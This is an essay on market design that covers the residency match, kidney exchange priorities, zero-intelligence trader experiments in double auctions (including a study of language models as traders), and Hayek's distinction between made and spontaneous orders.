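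Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, state their goal as stable matchings "as favorable as possible to applicants". The hospitals accepted this without much argument once they saw how few matches the new algorithm would change. The NRMP's board voted for the algorithm in May 1997, and the program first used it in 1998. The match is a poor test of whether a designer can settle a conflict of interest, because the conflict turned out to be tiny. Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, notes that the results bore out what Peranson had said in 1995 in defending the old system against its critics. On Sönmez's account, the designers let applicants propose mainly to remove any doubt about fairness.

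### The lawsuit over pay

Letting applicants propose could not change wages, which hospitals set before the match begins. A US Justice Department investigation of the market in the mid-1990s ended in a narrow agreement about the practices of one association of family medicine directors. Sixteen law firms brought a class action in 2002 on behalf of three former residents, claiming that the match was a conspiracy to hold down pay in violation of the Sherman Antitrust Act (Roth 2009, *What Have We Learned from Market Design?*).

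Muriel Niederle and Roth compared medical specialties that used a centralised match with those that didn't, and found no difference in pay. The comparison counts against the claim that matching lowers wages in specialist training. It is less informative about first jobs, since nearly all of them go through the match, leaving little to compare them with. Roth was also defending a system he had helped to build. In 2004 Congress passed a law describing the match as pro-competitive, and the court dismissed the antitrust case. In 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether the match should keep its antitrust protection.

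The 1995 complaints and the suit raised different questions of ownership. The students accepted that the NRMP should run the market and asked it to favour them. The former residents argued that hospitals should not jointly run such a market at all, and the 2004 law closed off the main legal route for that objection.

### Keeping a market in repair

By 2023 Roth was comparing market design to owning a house, which needs new wiring when the owner buys an electric car. The algorithm has run smoothly since 1998, but the problems are now in the stages before it. Electronic forms let applicants apply to far more hospitals than before, and when some send more applications, others want to as well. Some hospitals invited more applicants to interview than they had slots for and gave the slots to those who replied first. In response, many specialties now let applicants signal special interest in a limited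 number of hospitals. Most chose single-digit limits, but orthopaedic surgery chose 30, and early reports suggest that its hospitals now ignore even strong applicants who haven't signalled them.

Roth has also had to resist changes. The American Medical Association funded and promoted one proposal to fill half of all obstetrics and gynaecology posts in an early match. A simulation with past applicants' lists indicated that this would harm many more applicants than it helped, and the proposal seems to have been dropped.

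The roles of designer and operator have overlapped over 25 years. Peranson was already running the old algorithm when he helped design the new one. Roth was an outside expert in 1995, but he joined the NRMP's board for a term that began in 2020 and so became one of the people who set the market's aims. Designers may also need to ask again whether applicants or hospitals should propose. If cheap remote interviews lead to much longer rank lists, the choice could affect more people, although later theory suggests that the number stays small when applicants outnumber posts, as they did in 2023.

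### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange has no prices, because nearly every country forbids paying for organs. In the United States, almost 90,000 people were on the waiting list for a kidney from a deceased donor in 2022, and 4,423 died that year while waiting. Living people can donate one kidney, but a willing donor often has the wrong blood type, or the patient has antibodies against the donor's tissue.

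Two such pairs can swap kidneys if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Three or more pairs can form a longer cycle, in which each donor gives to the next patient and the last gives to the first. Surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A two-way swap therefore needs four operating rooms, and a three-way cycle needs six. A chain starts with someone who offers a kidney to no one in particular. That kidney goes to a patient whose own donor gives to the next patient, and so on. Because every pair in a chain receives a kidney before giving one, surgeons can spread the operations over time. Chains now account for most American exchanges.

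In 2003 Roth, Sönmez and Utku Ünver sent transplant surgeons a paper on kidney exchanges among any number of patient-donor pairs. Only one surgeon, Frank Delmonico, replied, and he and his colleagues were not ready to perform exchanges involving more than two pairs. The economists worked out a simpler scheme for two-way swaps, which the New England programme used when it opened. The surgeons thus changed the aim, which became to find the best set of exchanges that hospitals were prepared to perform.

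To choose the exchanges, a program lists every cycle and chain within the permitted length. Let *w(e)* be the total weight of the patients who would receive a kidney in exchange *e*, and let *x(e)* be 1 if the exchange goes ahead and 0 otherwise. The program chooses the values of *x* that maximize the sum of *w(e)x(e)*, with no pair in more than one exchange. If every patient has a weight of 1, the sum is the number of transplants.

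Suppose Nora and Omar could swap donors, or Omar could join a three-way cycle with Pia and Raj. Omar can take part in only one exchange, so the program has to choose. If it maximizes the number of transplants, it picks the cycle and Nora gets no kidney. If Nora is a child and has a weight of 5 while the others have a weight of 1, the swap scores 6 and the cycle scores 3. The program then picks the swap, so Nora and Omar get kidneys, Pia and Raj do not, and there is one transplant fewer. A weight of 5 means the program values Nora's transplant more than those of four other people combined.

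Committees have usually set such weights ad hoc. Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, drew them from public judgements instead. They first asked people recruited online which facts about patients ought to count. They then described eight imaginary patient profiles, which differed in age, drinking habits and general health, and asked people to choose who should get a kidney. They used a statistical model to turn the choices into weights. Young, healthy people who drank little received the highest weight, and older heavy drinkers in poor health received the lowest.

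The researchers used the weights only to choose between solutions with the same number of transplants, so Nora could not have displaced both Pia and Raj. In simulations, patients with favoured profiles received more kidneys, and other patients fewer, than when the program ignored the profiles. Weights that ranked the patients in the same order gave similar results, whatever their exact size.

The method gives members of the public some of the power that committees had, but the researchers kept much of it. They chose which of the suggested facts to use and decided that weights should only break ties. Online respondents also don't have to face the patients or defend their choices, and their view of drinkers may partly reflect blame. A transplant committee can have the same prejudice, but people know whom to complain to.

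Hospitals also have aims of their own. Suppose a hospital has two pairs that can swap with each other, and each could also swap with a different pair elsewhere. A national program that knew about all four pairs could arrange four transplants. Swapping in-house produces only two, but the hospital's own patients get kidneys either way, and it avoids negotiating over operating rooms. If only one of its pairs has a match elsewhere, the hospital has a stronger reason not to report them, because the program might choose the outside match and leave the hospital's other patient waiting. Hospitals therefore have an incentive to swap their easy-to-match pairs in-house and send the program the hard ones. In 2014, more than 60 per cent of American exchange transplants still took place within a single hospital. Roth attributes this to the difficulty of coordinating hospitals, and he includes making it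 safe for them to take part among the problems a designer has to solve.

### Whose values should the designer use?

Sönmez thinks that the engineering approach suits economists who have already been hired. An NRMP board in a crisis is open to change, but most institutions aren't, so an outsider has to persuade them. His "minimalist" method starts with the aims of the people who run an institution and others with a stake in it, which the economist may have to learn from its history. The economist then changes only the parts that frustrate those aims. The officials should feel that the result is the institution they had meant to build.

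Policymakers may have aims that economists don't usually pursue. In 2007 England banned a way of assigning school places that rewarded parents for listing schools strategically. The education secretary, Alan Johnson, said it had made parents play an "admissions game" with their children's future. Sönmez interprets this to mean that Johnson wanted honest applications partly for their own sake, not just for their effect on who went where.

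Sönmez also counts it as a kind of proof when officials reach the same design without the economists' help. He and a co-author criticised a rule for public jobs that India's Supreme Court laid down in 1995, and the court later abandoned the rule. This is good evidence that the criticism was sound, but weaker evidence that the critics had found what the court wanted all along, because the judges may have changed their minds.

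Economists who defer to stakeholders must also decide which ones. Students, hospital directors and rural administrators wanted different things from the match. Sönmez considers only aims that people can discuss in public, which would exclude a secret wish to hold down wages. He concedes that a reformer who leaves most of an institution alone may preserve its bad aims along with its good ones. His remedy is to describe every design that meets the public aims, so that officials can see which features they do not need.

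The economist Zoë Hitzig worries about the aims themselves. She uses the term "normative gap" for the distance between the formal criteria that designers satisfy and what justice requires in the world as it is. The residency match has such a gap. Stability means that nobody can improve on their match given the lists. But before the pandemic, applicants usually paid their own way to interviews, so a student with less money could afford fewer and would have a shorter list. A matching based on those lists can be stable and still unfair to that student. Travel costs are outside the algorithm's control, so a proof of stability can't show that the market treats applicants justly.

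Shengwu Li gives designers a more modest job, asking them for informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions. Policymakers often know their field well but struggle to state their ethical requirements exactly. Economists are good at making such requirements precise and can point out when two of them conflict. On this view, Roth was right to tell the administrators about the conflict between stability and rural staffing, but the choice between them belonged to the profession. An economist should likewise tell a transplant committee that a weight of 5 may prevent other patients from getting transplants, and let the committee choose the number.

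Neutrality is harder when people disagree about which positions are reasonable. Some of Freedman's respondents would give heavy drinkers lower priority. A designer will offer this view to the committee as an option if they think it is a fair view about responsibility, and leave it out if they think it is prejudice. Either way, the designer makes an ethical judgement before the committee sees the choices.

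## The view that efficiency lies in the rules: experiments with zero-intelligence traders

Roth, Li and Sönmez disagree about how much of a market's objective its designer should decide, but all three expect a good result to depend on somebody's careful choices. By contrast, some economists who run trading experiments think a market's rules can produce efficiency even if the traders don't know what they are doing, the operator cares about something else and the market has no purpose of its own.

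The evidence comes from the double auction, a market in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Most of the world's centralised stock exchanges use some form of it, as do many markets for commodities and electricity.

### Smith's student traders

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin published an experiment in which buyers and sellers met at random and bargained in pairs. Prices fluctuated, and the traders missed a good part of the possible gains. Vernon Smith's 1962 version changed the rules so that anyone could call out a bid or an ask at any time and everybody heard every offer and trade.

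Smith gave each student volunteer a private figure, which was the most a buyer could pay for a unit or the least a seller could accept. Together these figures determine an equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. If everyone trades at that price, the market realises all the possible gains. No student knew anyone else's figure, so none could work out the equilibrium. Each experiment ran for several short trading "days", and each student kept the same figure throughout.

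In most of the ten experiments, prices moved towards the equilibrium anyway. Smith measured how close they got using a coefficient, α = 100σ/*P*, where *P* is the equilibrium price and σ is the standard deviation of trade prices around it. In one market α fell from 11.8 on the first day to 3.5 on the fifth, so a typical trade was by then within about 4 per cent of the equilibrium. The result was relevant to a question the economist Friedrich Hayek had raised in 1945 about how trading can use knowledge scattered among many people.

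Smith also varied the rules, and in one experiment only sellers could name prices, as in a shop. Prices started above the equilibrium, but from the second day they fell below it and stayed there. When Smith let buyers bid again, prices moved back towards the equilibrium at once. The rules clearly mattered, but his students also wanted to do well and could learn from one day to the next, so the experiments did not show how much of the success was due to them.

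### One line of code

*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder 2023) describes how Sunder came across an answer by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on program trading, he designed a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded by keyboard, then wrote programs to trade for them, and then asked him to enter a program of his own. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A seller's program offered to sell at a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer's program bid a random price between zero and its value. Twelve copies of the program traded with one another and realised about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, as the students had. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake and found many bugs, but none that changed the result.

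Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared three kinds of trader in five markets, each with its own supply and demand. The human traders were graduate business students, according to Ladley's review of this research. The unconstrained programs chose prices at random from the permitted range, including prices at which they would lose money. The constrained programs also chose at random, but the experimenters barred them from buying above their value or selling below their cost. Neither kind of program had a memory, learned or tried to make a profit. Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, reproduce the mean efficiency of each market as a percentage.

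| Market | Random traders, free to make losses | Random traders, barred from losses | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

Average efficiency over the five markets, unweighted, was 78 per cent for the random traders who could make losses, 99 per cent for those who couldn't, and 98 per cent for the business students. Banning losses was therefore enough to raise the random traders to the students' level, and in the fifth market those traders beat the students by seven points. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes "largely from its structure, independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

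Gary Becker anticipated their idea in 1962. He showed that consumers who choose at random among the things they can afford will still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises, because fewer of the combinations within their budget include much of it. His model had no auction, so he could not use it to study what the rules of trading contribute.

### Two buyers and two sellers

A small example shows why the ban on losses has such a large effect. Suppose prices can be anything from $0 to $10. Two buyers value a good at $9 and $3, two sellers have costs of $1 and $7, and each of the four can trade one unit. The best outcome is a single sale from the $1 seller to the $9 buyer, for a gain of $8.

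If all four name prices at random and continue until nobody is left, everyone eventually trades. The goods are worth $12 in total to the buyers and cost the sellers $8. The total gain is therefore $4, regardless of who trades with whom or at what price, and the market is 50 per cent efficient.

If the rules now ban losses, the $3 buyer never bids above $3 and the $7 seller never asks for less than $7, so these two can't trade with each other. If the $9 buyer and the $1 seller trade first, the market ends there with 100 per cent efficiency. If either of them trades with someone else first, the two people left over can also trade. Each sale then brings a gain of $2, and efficiency is back at 50 per cent.

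Suppose that buyers and sellers meet in random pairs and each names a random price within their own limits. The $9 buyer bids anywhere from $0 to $9, and the $1 seller asks anywhere from $1 to $10. The possible combinations form a square with sides of 9, and those in which the bid is at least as high as the ask fill a triangle with an area of 32, so the pair trades in 32 of every 81 meetings on average. The $9 buyer and the $7 seller trade in 2 of every 27 meetings, or 6 of 81, as do the $3 buyer and the $1 seller. The trade between the $9 buyer and the $1 seller therefore comes first 32 times in 44, and the average efficiency is 86 per cent.

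One more rule raises efficiency further. All four traders name their prices at the same time, and the market matches the highest bid with the lowest ask if they cross. If they don't, everyone tries again. To trade, the $3 buyer must now outbid the $9 buyer as well as reach the ask. The good trade comes first 20 times in 22, and average efficiency rises to 95 per cent.

The ban prevents the worst trade, and it also makes a high bid informative, because only a buyer who values the good highly can make one. Without the ban, the rule that puts the highest bid first would be useless, because everyone would name prices from the whole range and either buyer would be equally likely to make the best bid.

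### What each rule adds

In a second paper, *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997), Gode and Sunder explained the high efficiency by the rules that an outsider can observe. Sunder's later summary adds the rules one at a time, starting with a market that has one unit for sale, which costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at a lower figure, *b*. If the unit goes to someone at random, it almost certainly goes to one of the crowd, and efficiency is close to *b*, which may be close to zero.

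Suppose next that the highest sealed bid wins and bidders must honour their bids, but they all still bid at random below their own values. In a large crowd somebody will bid almost *b*, so the first buyer wins only if her own random bid is higher than that, which happens with probability 1 − *b*. If she loses, the market forgoes 1 − *b* of the possible gain. The expected loss is therefore *b*(1 − *b*), which is never more than a quarter. Two rules have raised the lowest possible average efficiency from zero to 75 per cent. By Sunder's calculation, letting the seller post random asks as well raises it to 81 per cent, because a bad trade then requires both a low bid from the first buyer and a low ask from the seller.

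Mistakes are rare but cause large losses when the crowd values the unit at very little, and they become more common but cause smaller losses as the crowd's valuation approaches the first buyer's. The market's results improve as they would if someone were weighing the size of a loss against its likelihood, although none of the random bidders does this.

### Reasoning outside the head

These results fit a general account by the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark (1997), in *Economic Reason*, objects that much economics ignores the time limits and surroundings in which people think. He describes reasoning as a repeated process of adapting to circumstances, under extreme time pressure, that relies on structures outside the reasoner. Markets and other institutions are such structures and act as scaffolding. A trader who can see the best bid and the best ask doesn't need a theory of supply and demand,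 only a rough idea of whether the price suits her. On this view, some of the reasoning behind a sensible result takes place in the institution around her.

Philip Mirowski, the historian who disputed the official story of the spectrum auctions, treats markets as automata, machines that turn bids into trades and prices by fixed steps. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, report that he credits the zero-intelligence research with the important insight that, under controlled conditions, an economist can study the effects of the rules separately from the traders' abilities. Sunder similarly calls market institutions artefacts that societies use to overcome the limits of human thinking.

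If markets are scaffolding, as Clark argues, their efficiency should depend on the traders, because scaffolding helps only people who respond to it in a suitable way. If a market is instead an automaton whose users hardly matter, as Mirowski argues, its efficiency should survive a change of traders. Most of the later experiments test this second idea.

### Who enforces the ban on losses?

The most damaging criticism is of the ban itself. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that no market has such a rule or could have one. An organiser can sensibly stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But if the $3 buyer arrives with $9, the organiser can't hold her bids below $3 without knowing that the good is worth only $3 to her. Enforcing this would take interrogations, searches and confiscation, they point out, and she could still lie. Gode and Sunder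 could impose the ban only because they had assigned the values themselves.

Ordinary buyers avoid overpaying by choice. Economists call this individual rationality, which means that a person takes part only in trades that leave her no worse off. If the ban on loss-making trades is a fact about traders, then this minimal rationality raised efficiency from 78 to 99 per cent in Gode and Sunder's experiments, because the auction rules were the same for both kinds of random trader. Gjerstad and Shachat add that Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had proved a more general result in 1975. In their trading process, random proposals lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, provided that nobody proposes a trade that would leave the proposer worse off.

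Sunder replies that the no-loss condition is so weak that one can hardly tell it apart from the budget and settlement limits that markets do impose. This is fair for a dealer who buys to resell, because if she keeps paying more than she can get back, she runs out of money, and the exchange shuts her out when she can't settle. It is less convincing for someone who buys a painting to hang at home, since she can overpay for years without going bankrupt. Sunder also writes that he and Gode assume traders who "have the judgment to avoid losses", which comes close to conceding the point.

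Yet good sense isn't enough by itself. Chamberlin's students presumably had some, and they did poorly when they bargained in pairs. LiCalzi and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they kept the same random, loss-avoiding traders and changed one rule. In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so everyone whose offer had failed could make a new one. Gode and Sunder mentioned this rule only as a simplification. LiCalzi and colleagues ran 500 simulated markets of 200 traders with the rule, and 500 in which an offer stayed on the books until someone accepted it, so that each trader made only one. Average efficiency was 91 per cent with the rule and 50 per cent without it, and the worst run with the rule was more efficient than the best run without it.

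This result supports the claim that rules matter, but it is a problem for the view that the double auction itself produces efficiency. LiCalzi and colleagues consider the rule of discarding every offer after each trade unrealistic, although they found that milder versions work about as well. Human traders don't need the rule because they can decide for themselves to withdraw a bid that isn't working and make another. The rule replaced that decision in Gode and Sunder's simulations.

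### Prices, and traders who adjust

Efficiency concerns who ends up with the goods. Gode and Sunder also claimed that prices converge towards the equilibrium, but in this respect the random traders look much less like people. Prices in a simulated market do settle within a single day, because buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early, which narrows the range of prices left to the others. But the next day starts with the full range again, because random traders, unlike people, don't learn from the day before.

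Gjerstad and Shachat compared 150 simulated trading periods with later periods from five sessions with human traders. The median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for the random traders and 1.70 for the people. They also tested programs that used past offers to estimate how likely each price was to be accepted, then chose the price with the best expected profit. The median for these programs was 1.74, so a modest amount of learning was enough to match the human figure. Sunder acknowledges that prices varied more among the random traders, and suggests that the zero-intelligence model describes the early part of trading well while equilibrium theory describes where trading ends up.

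The computer scientist Dave Cliff, working with Janet Bruten, had found that in a market of random traders, the average price comes close to the equilibrium only if supply and demand slope about equally steeply. If there are plenty of sellers, each with a cost of $5, and a few buyers with values of $7, $8 and $9, competition among the sellers should push the price down to $5. But random sellers ask for anything between $5 and $10. No trade can take place below $5 and nearly all take place above it, so the average stays too high however long they trade.

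In this example the market is still fully efficient if trading goes on long enough, since all three buyers get a unit and it makes no difference who sells it to them. But the gains are divided wrongly, because sellers keep profits that competition should have taken from them. According to Niu and Parsons, Cliff and Bruten accepted that the rules play a major part in efficiency and disputed only the claim about prices. Hanifan, Watson and colleagues, including Cliff, go further in *Time Matters* (2021), saying that random traders are less efficient than people in such markets. Smith's students also missed the equilibrium when he gave them a flat supply, settling on a stable price above it.

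Cliff's remedy was a program called ZIP, for "zero intelligence plus". A ZIP buyer starts with a profit margin. If a unit is worth $100 to it and its margin is 20 per cent, it bids $80. When a rival buys a unit with a bid of $70, the program raises its margin, since it could have paid less. When a rival's bid of $85 fails, the program lowers its margin. Each adjustment moves the margin only part of the way, so one odd trade has little effect. Markets of ZIP traders behaved like human ones in all of Smith's original set-ups, whether supply was steep or flat. In some of them, the gap between traders' profits and what they would have earned at the equilibrium price was about a tenth as large as it was for the random traders.

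More intelligent traders don't always make a market more efficient, however. In a 1990 tournament at the Santa Fe Institute, 30 programs competed in double auctions for prize money. The winning program, written by the economist Todd Kaplan, waited until the best bid and the best ask were close together and then took the deal. This works as long as other traders do the negotiating. When the organisers later ran simulations in which successful strategies became more common, Kaplan's program became the majority and efficiency fell.

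### Language models in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with large language models as traders. Other researchers had put such models into one-sided auctions, but a double auction also shows how they behave as sellers. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with private limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. Each market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns. At each turn, the program picked a random trader who had not yet traded in that round and let it make an offer, which had to improve on the best one standing. An offer that reached the other side's best price produced a trade immediately.

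The market accepted loss-making offers, but the instructions to each model banned it from trading beyond its limit. This puts the ban with the traders, where Gjerstad and Shachat say it belongs.

Struski and colleagues tested three models, ran each market ten times and averaged the results. Smith reported no comparable efficiency figures for his students.

| Traders | Trades per round | Efficiency by round, lowest to highest | Price dispersion (α), first round | Price dispersion (α), fifth round |
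|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79 to 91% | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | 58 to 83% | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 36 to 67% | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Smith's students (1962) | 5 to 7 | – | 11.8 | 3.5 |

None of the models converged fully. GPT-5.4 mini came closest and was the only one to reproduce the steady tightening of prices that Smith saw, but its prices in the last round were still about three times as dispersed as the students'.

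Most of the trouble came from haggling. The models usually improved on the best offer by one cent, which protects a trader's profit but wastes turns. GPT-5.4 rarely accepted a price until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Closing a $2 gap a cent at a time takes 200 of the round's 300 turns, so many rounds ended before traders who could have gained from a deal had made one. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted sooner, on average when the gap was about 50 cents. Struski and colleagues admit that longer rounds might have produced more trades from GPT-5.4, but argue that a market that takes longer to reach equilibrium is less efficient until it gets there.

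They call it surprising that the smallest model made the best market, but they don't claim that small models trade better. They did not design the experiment to test size, and three models from two companies would be a poor basis for a general rule. They mention another study that found that larger models traded less like human investors, and recommend a separate experiment on the question.

Gode and Sunder's constrained random programs never averaged below 97 per cent efficiency, and GPT-5.4 never rose above 67. These figures don't establish that random traders would have beaten GPT-5.4, because supply and demand, the number of turns and the treatment of old offers all differed, and Struski and colleagues did not run random traders under their own rules. But their three models traded under identical rules with identical limits, and efficiency in the second round ranged from 59 to 86 per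 cent. That range is hard to reconcile with the view that a market's users hardly matter. Clark's account of scaffolding fits the results better, since GPT-5.4 could see all the prices but mostly failed to use them.

### Efficiency as an effect and as a goal

The experiments suggest that a double auction is efficient when its rules give priority to the best offers and its traders refuse losses, get enough chances to trade, and take them. Each condition can fail while the others hold. Random traders who accepted losses wasted half of the gains in one market, traders who avoided losses but could make only one offer wasted half in another, and GPT-5.4 wasted even more in its worst round by holding out. The rules explain much of why ignorant traders can do well, but Gode and Sunder's phrase "independent of traders' motivation" is too strong.

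Even if they had been entirely right, and any traders at all reached 99 per cent under these rules, efficiency would still be only a regular effect of the rules. In the market of four, the $3 buyer sometimes gets to the $1 seller first, and half of the possible gain is lost. The trade is valid under the rules, and the auction carries on. It couldn't do otherwise, because efficiency depends on private values that the traders never report. Gode and Sunder could calculate it only because they had assigned the values. In the Incentive Auction, by contrast, the bids showed whether the payments covered the costs.

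The same rules also have effects that nobody would call their goal. In Cliff's markets with flat supply, for example, random trading regularly gives sellers too much money. Efficiency stands out among the rules' effects because people want it.

Sunder suggests that double auctions may have developed in human societies because they helped the people who used them. If so, then on Ruth Millikan's account of function, gains from trade could be what double auctions are for, even if nobody ever designed one with that in mind. But the experiments show only that the auctions are efficient, and we would need their history to know whether they spread for that reason. Sunder also notes a reason for doubt. An auction that collects offers and matches them in batches may be more efficient than one that trades continuously, yet people may still give up some efficiency for continuous trading because it finds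 a price sooner.

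## Hayek's view: made orders, spontaneous orders and markets built on purpose

If double auctions spread only because they helped the people who used them, they may never have served any particular person's objective. Hayek built a social theory around such arrangements and concluded that they have no purpose of their own, however useful people find them. He also considered what happens when someone writes the rules deliberately, as in every designed market.

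### Made orders and spontaneous orders

In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in three volumes in the 1970s, Hayek uses Greek words for two kinds of order. A *taxis*, or made order, is one that somebody sets up, such as a company or a government department. A *cosmos*, or spontaneous order, forms when many people follow general rules while each responds to their own circumstances.

A made order has to be simple enough for its maker to survey. It serves, or once served, its maker's purpose, and people can usually see it directly. A spontaneous order can be too complex for any mind to grasp, and people may need a theory to notice it. Since nobody made it, it "cannot legitimately be said to have a particular purpose".

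*Kinds of Order in Society* (1981), a reprint of an essay that Hayek published in the 1960s, compares spontaneous orders to crystals. Nobody could build a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time, but a chemist can create the conditions in which one forms. She controls its general character, but not where a given molecule goes or even how large the crystals grow. Hayek thinks lawmakers face the same tradeoff. By relying on rules, they can bring about far more complex arrangements than they could plan, but they lose most of their control over each person's position.

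Hayek allows that a spontaneous order involves purpose in one loose sense. Its members may have habits that tend to preserve it, perhaps because people with those habits did better within it. Biologists use "purpose" as shorthand for this, but Hayek prefers "function". His usage is close to Ruth Millikan's account of function.

The two kinds of order also need different rules. In an organisation, rules fill the gaps that commands leave, and they depend on a person's post, so a hospital's porters and surgeons follow different ones. The rules behind a spontaneous order have to be the same for everyone, or at least for whole classes of people not identified by name, and they can't depend on what anyone is trying to achieve. Contract law, for example, binds a buyer to her agreement whatever she plans to do with the goods.

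### Economy and catallaxy

Hayek's second volume applies this to markets. In an economy in the strict sense, such as a household, farm or firm, somebody allocates limited means among competing ends according to one ranking. A family that can't afford both a new roof and a holiday has to decide which matters more. What people call a national economy is a network of many such economies, with no ranking of its own. Hayek calls this network a catallaxy, from a Greek verb that meant to exchange, to admit someone to the community and to turn an enemy into a friend. Two people can trade without agreeing on any end, and the more their needs differ, the more they are likely to gain.

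A catallaxy has no total that everyone in it is trying to increase. Suppose a town's workers and materials could produce either 10 loaves and 2 violins or 6 loaves and 4 violins. If the town makes only 6 loaves and 2 violins, it is wasting resources, as Hayek agrees. But neither of the first two combinations is larger than the other unless somebody decides how much bread matters relative to violins.

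Critics of markets have often pointed out that it would be circular to rank wants by price and then use that ranking to prove that the market satisfied the most important ones. What people will pay depends on their incomes, and their incomes depend on the market. Hayek accepts the objection. Other writers concluded that society needs some other scale of ends, but he thinks policy can do without any such scale and should aim to improve the chances that any person, picked at random, will achieve his or her own ends.

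Allocative efficiency is measured by adding up the gains from trade, which treats a rich bidder's extra dollar as equal to a poor one's. People who want a market to maximise this total have therefore chosen a ranking of ends, perhaps without noticing.

### When somebody writes the rules

For Hayek, a designed market is not necessarily a made order. He writes in the first volume that the rules behind a spontaneous order often grew up without a plan and that people then learned to improve them. But he finds it "at least conceivable" that such an order could rely entirely on deliberately made rules. It would still be spontaneous, because its particular form would depend on many facts that the rules' designer did not and could not know.

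Hayek separates the origin of rules from the sort of order that results. A street market may run on rules that a council wrote last month and still be a spontaneous order, because each stallholder pursues his own living. A fishing crew may follow customs that nobody wrote down and still be a made order, because its members work to a single end under a captain.

The passage is brief, and Hayek presents the case as a possibility. In the societies he knows, people deliberately design only some of the rules of law, and most rules of morals and custom grow without design. Market designers also build on existing rules, because bidders already know what a promise is and courts already enforce debts. But Hayek had expressed a similar idea before. His biographer, Bruce Caldwell, quotes an earlier essay in which Hayek said that governments can "plan" a system of general rules, equally applicable to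 all, that leaves individuals to decide what to do and how to earn a living.

Hayek's reason, that no one can foresee the details of the order, isn't enough by itself, because it would also make every large company a spontaneous order. The head of such a company can't foresee most of what her staff will do, and she hires them partly for knowledge she lacks. Hayek acknowledges this, and adds that in the most complex organisations the people at the top decide little beyond the general aim and who does what. He therefore also needs his other two conditions, general rules and the absence of a shared ranking of ends.

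In Hayek's view, when all three conditions hold, whoever writes a market's rules may have an aim for its general character, such as letting strangers trade safely and see one another's prices. The particular results come from the participants' many purposes, and there is no further objective for anyone to own.

### Four markets

The first question is who sets a market's ends. On a stock exchange, one trader is saving for retirement, another is insuring against a fall in the oil price and a third expects a company to fail. The firm that runs the exchange wants fees, but its rules work the same way for all of them. Telephone companies also bring their own plans to a spectrum auction, but Congress had listed the purposes of the sales, and officials could compare the result with that list. The residency match uses rankings from applicants and hospitals, while its board asked for stable results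 that favour applicants where possible. A ride-hailing company decides whether its software should aim for short waits, many trips or high revenue, although riders only want to get somewhere and drivers only want to earn money.

In all four cases, both the participants and the people in charge have ends, but the people in charge act on theirs in different ways. Nobody at a stock exchange checks whether the right people ended up with the shares. Spectrum officials check whether small businesses got licences, and the match's board chose the principle by which its algorithm selects among stable results.

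The markets compare a little differently on how general their rules are. An exchange's trading rules apply to anyone who trades, for as long as the exchange keeps them, which fits Hayek's requirement that rules cover an unknown number of people and cases. The match also does fairly well, since it treats each year's applicants alike and has a separate rule that applies to all couples. A spectrum auction's rules cover one sale, with a fixed set of licences and a list of registered bidders. Its discounts for small businesses technically meet Hayek's condition, because they go to a class rather than to named firms, but a regulator who has seen the list could define the class so that only one company qualifies.

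A ride-hailing company also has general terms of service, but its software offers a particular trip to a particular driver at a particular fare. This is an ordinary offer if the driver can refuse without consequence, but it begins to look like a manager's assignment if refusing loses her later trips.

The last test is whether the maker can foresee particular results. No exchange can predict who will hold a share next week or at what price. The Federal Communications Commission did not know which companies would win its auctions, and it held them partly to find out. The clearinghouse for doctors can't predict anyone's job before the lists arrive, but once it has them, it works out every placement. It can also run the same lists under another rule to compare the results.

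The match is hard to call spontaneous, because Hayek's orders draw on knowledge that is never "concentrated in a single mind", while the match depends on collecting everybody's rankings in one computer. The reasons behind the rankings do stay scattered. A student doesn't have to explain that she prefers Denver because her mother is ill. A ride-hailing company concentrates more knowledge, because it sees where every car and waiting passenger is and can try a fare in one city before using it elsewhere.

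The stock exchange therefore passes all three tests, and the ride-hailing platform comes close to failing all three. The auction and the match pass in some respects and fail in others. These results don't fit neatly into a theory with two categories, but they are useful because they show which features of each market reflect its makers' influence.

### Sandefur's objection

Some of Hayek's admirers doubt that the distinction between made and spontaneous orders holds up. In a 2009 exchange on Cato Unbound, an online forum, the lawyer Timothy Sandefur argued that it depends on how broadly the observer looks. A company's new paperwork policy is a made order within the company, since an executive devised and imposed it, but it is also one of many experiments in the spontaneous process of the whole economy. Hayek says that judges may lay down new rules because nobody designed the structure of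 the system "as a whole", and Sandefur replies that nothing is constructed if one takes a broad enough view.

If Sandefur is right, Hayek has no basis for objecting to planning, because any plan is also part of some larger spontaneous order. Sandefur imagines an architect who waits a year to see where students walk before laying the paths on a new campus. When he returns to pour the concrete, his Hayekian friend tells him to wait another year because the students and their routes have changed.

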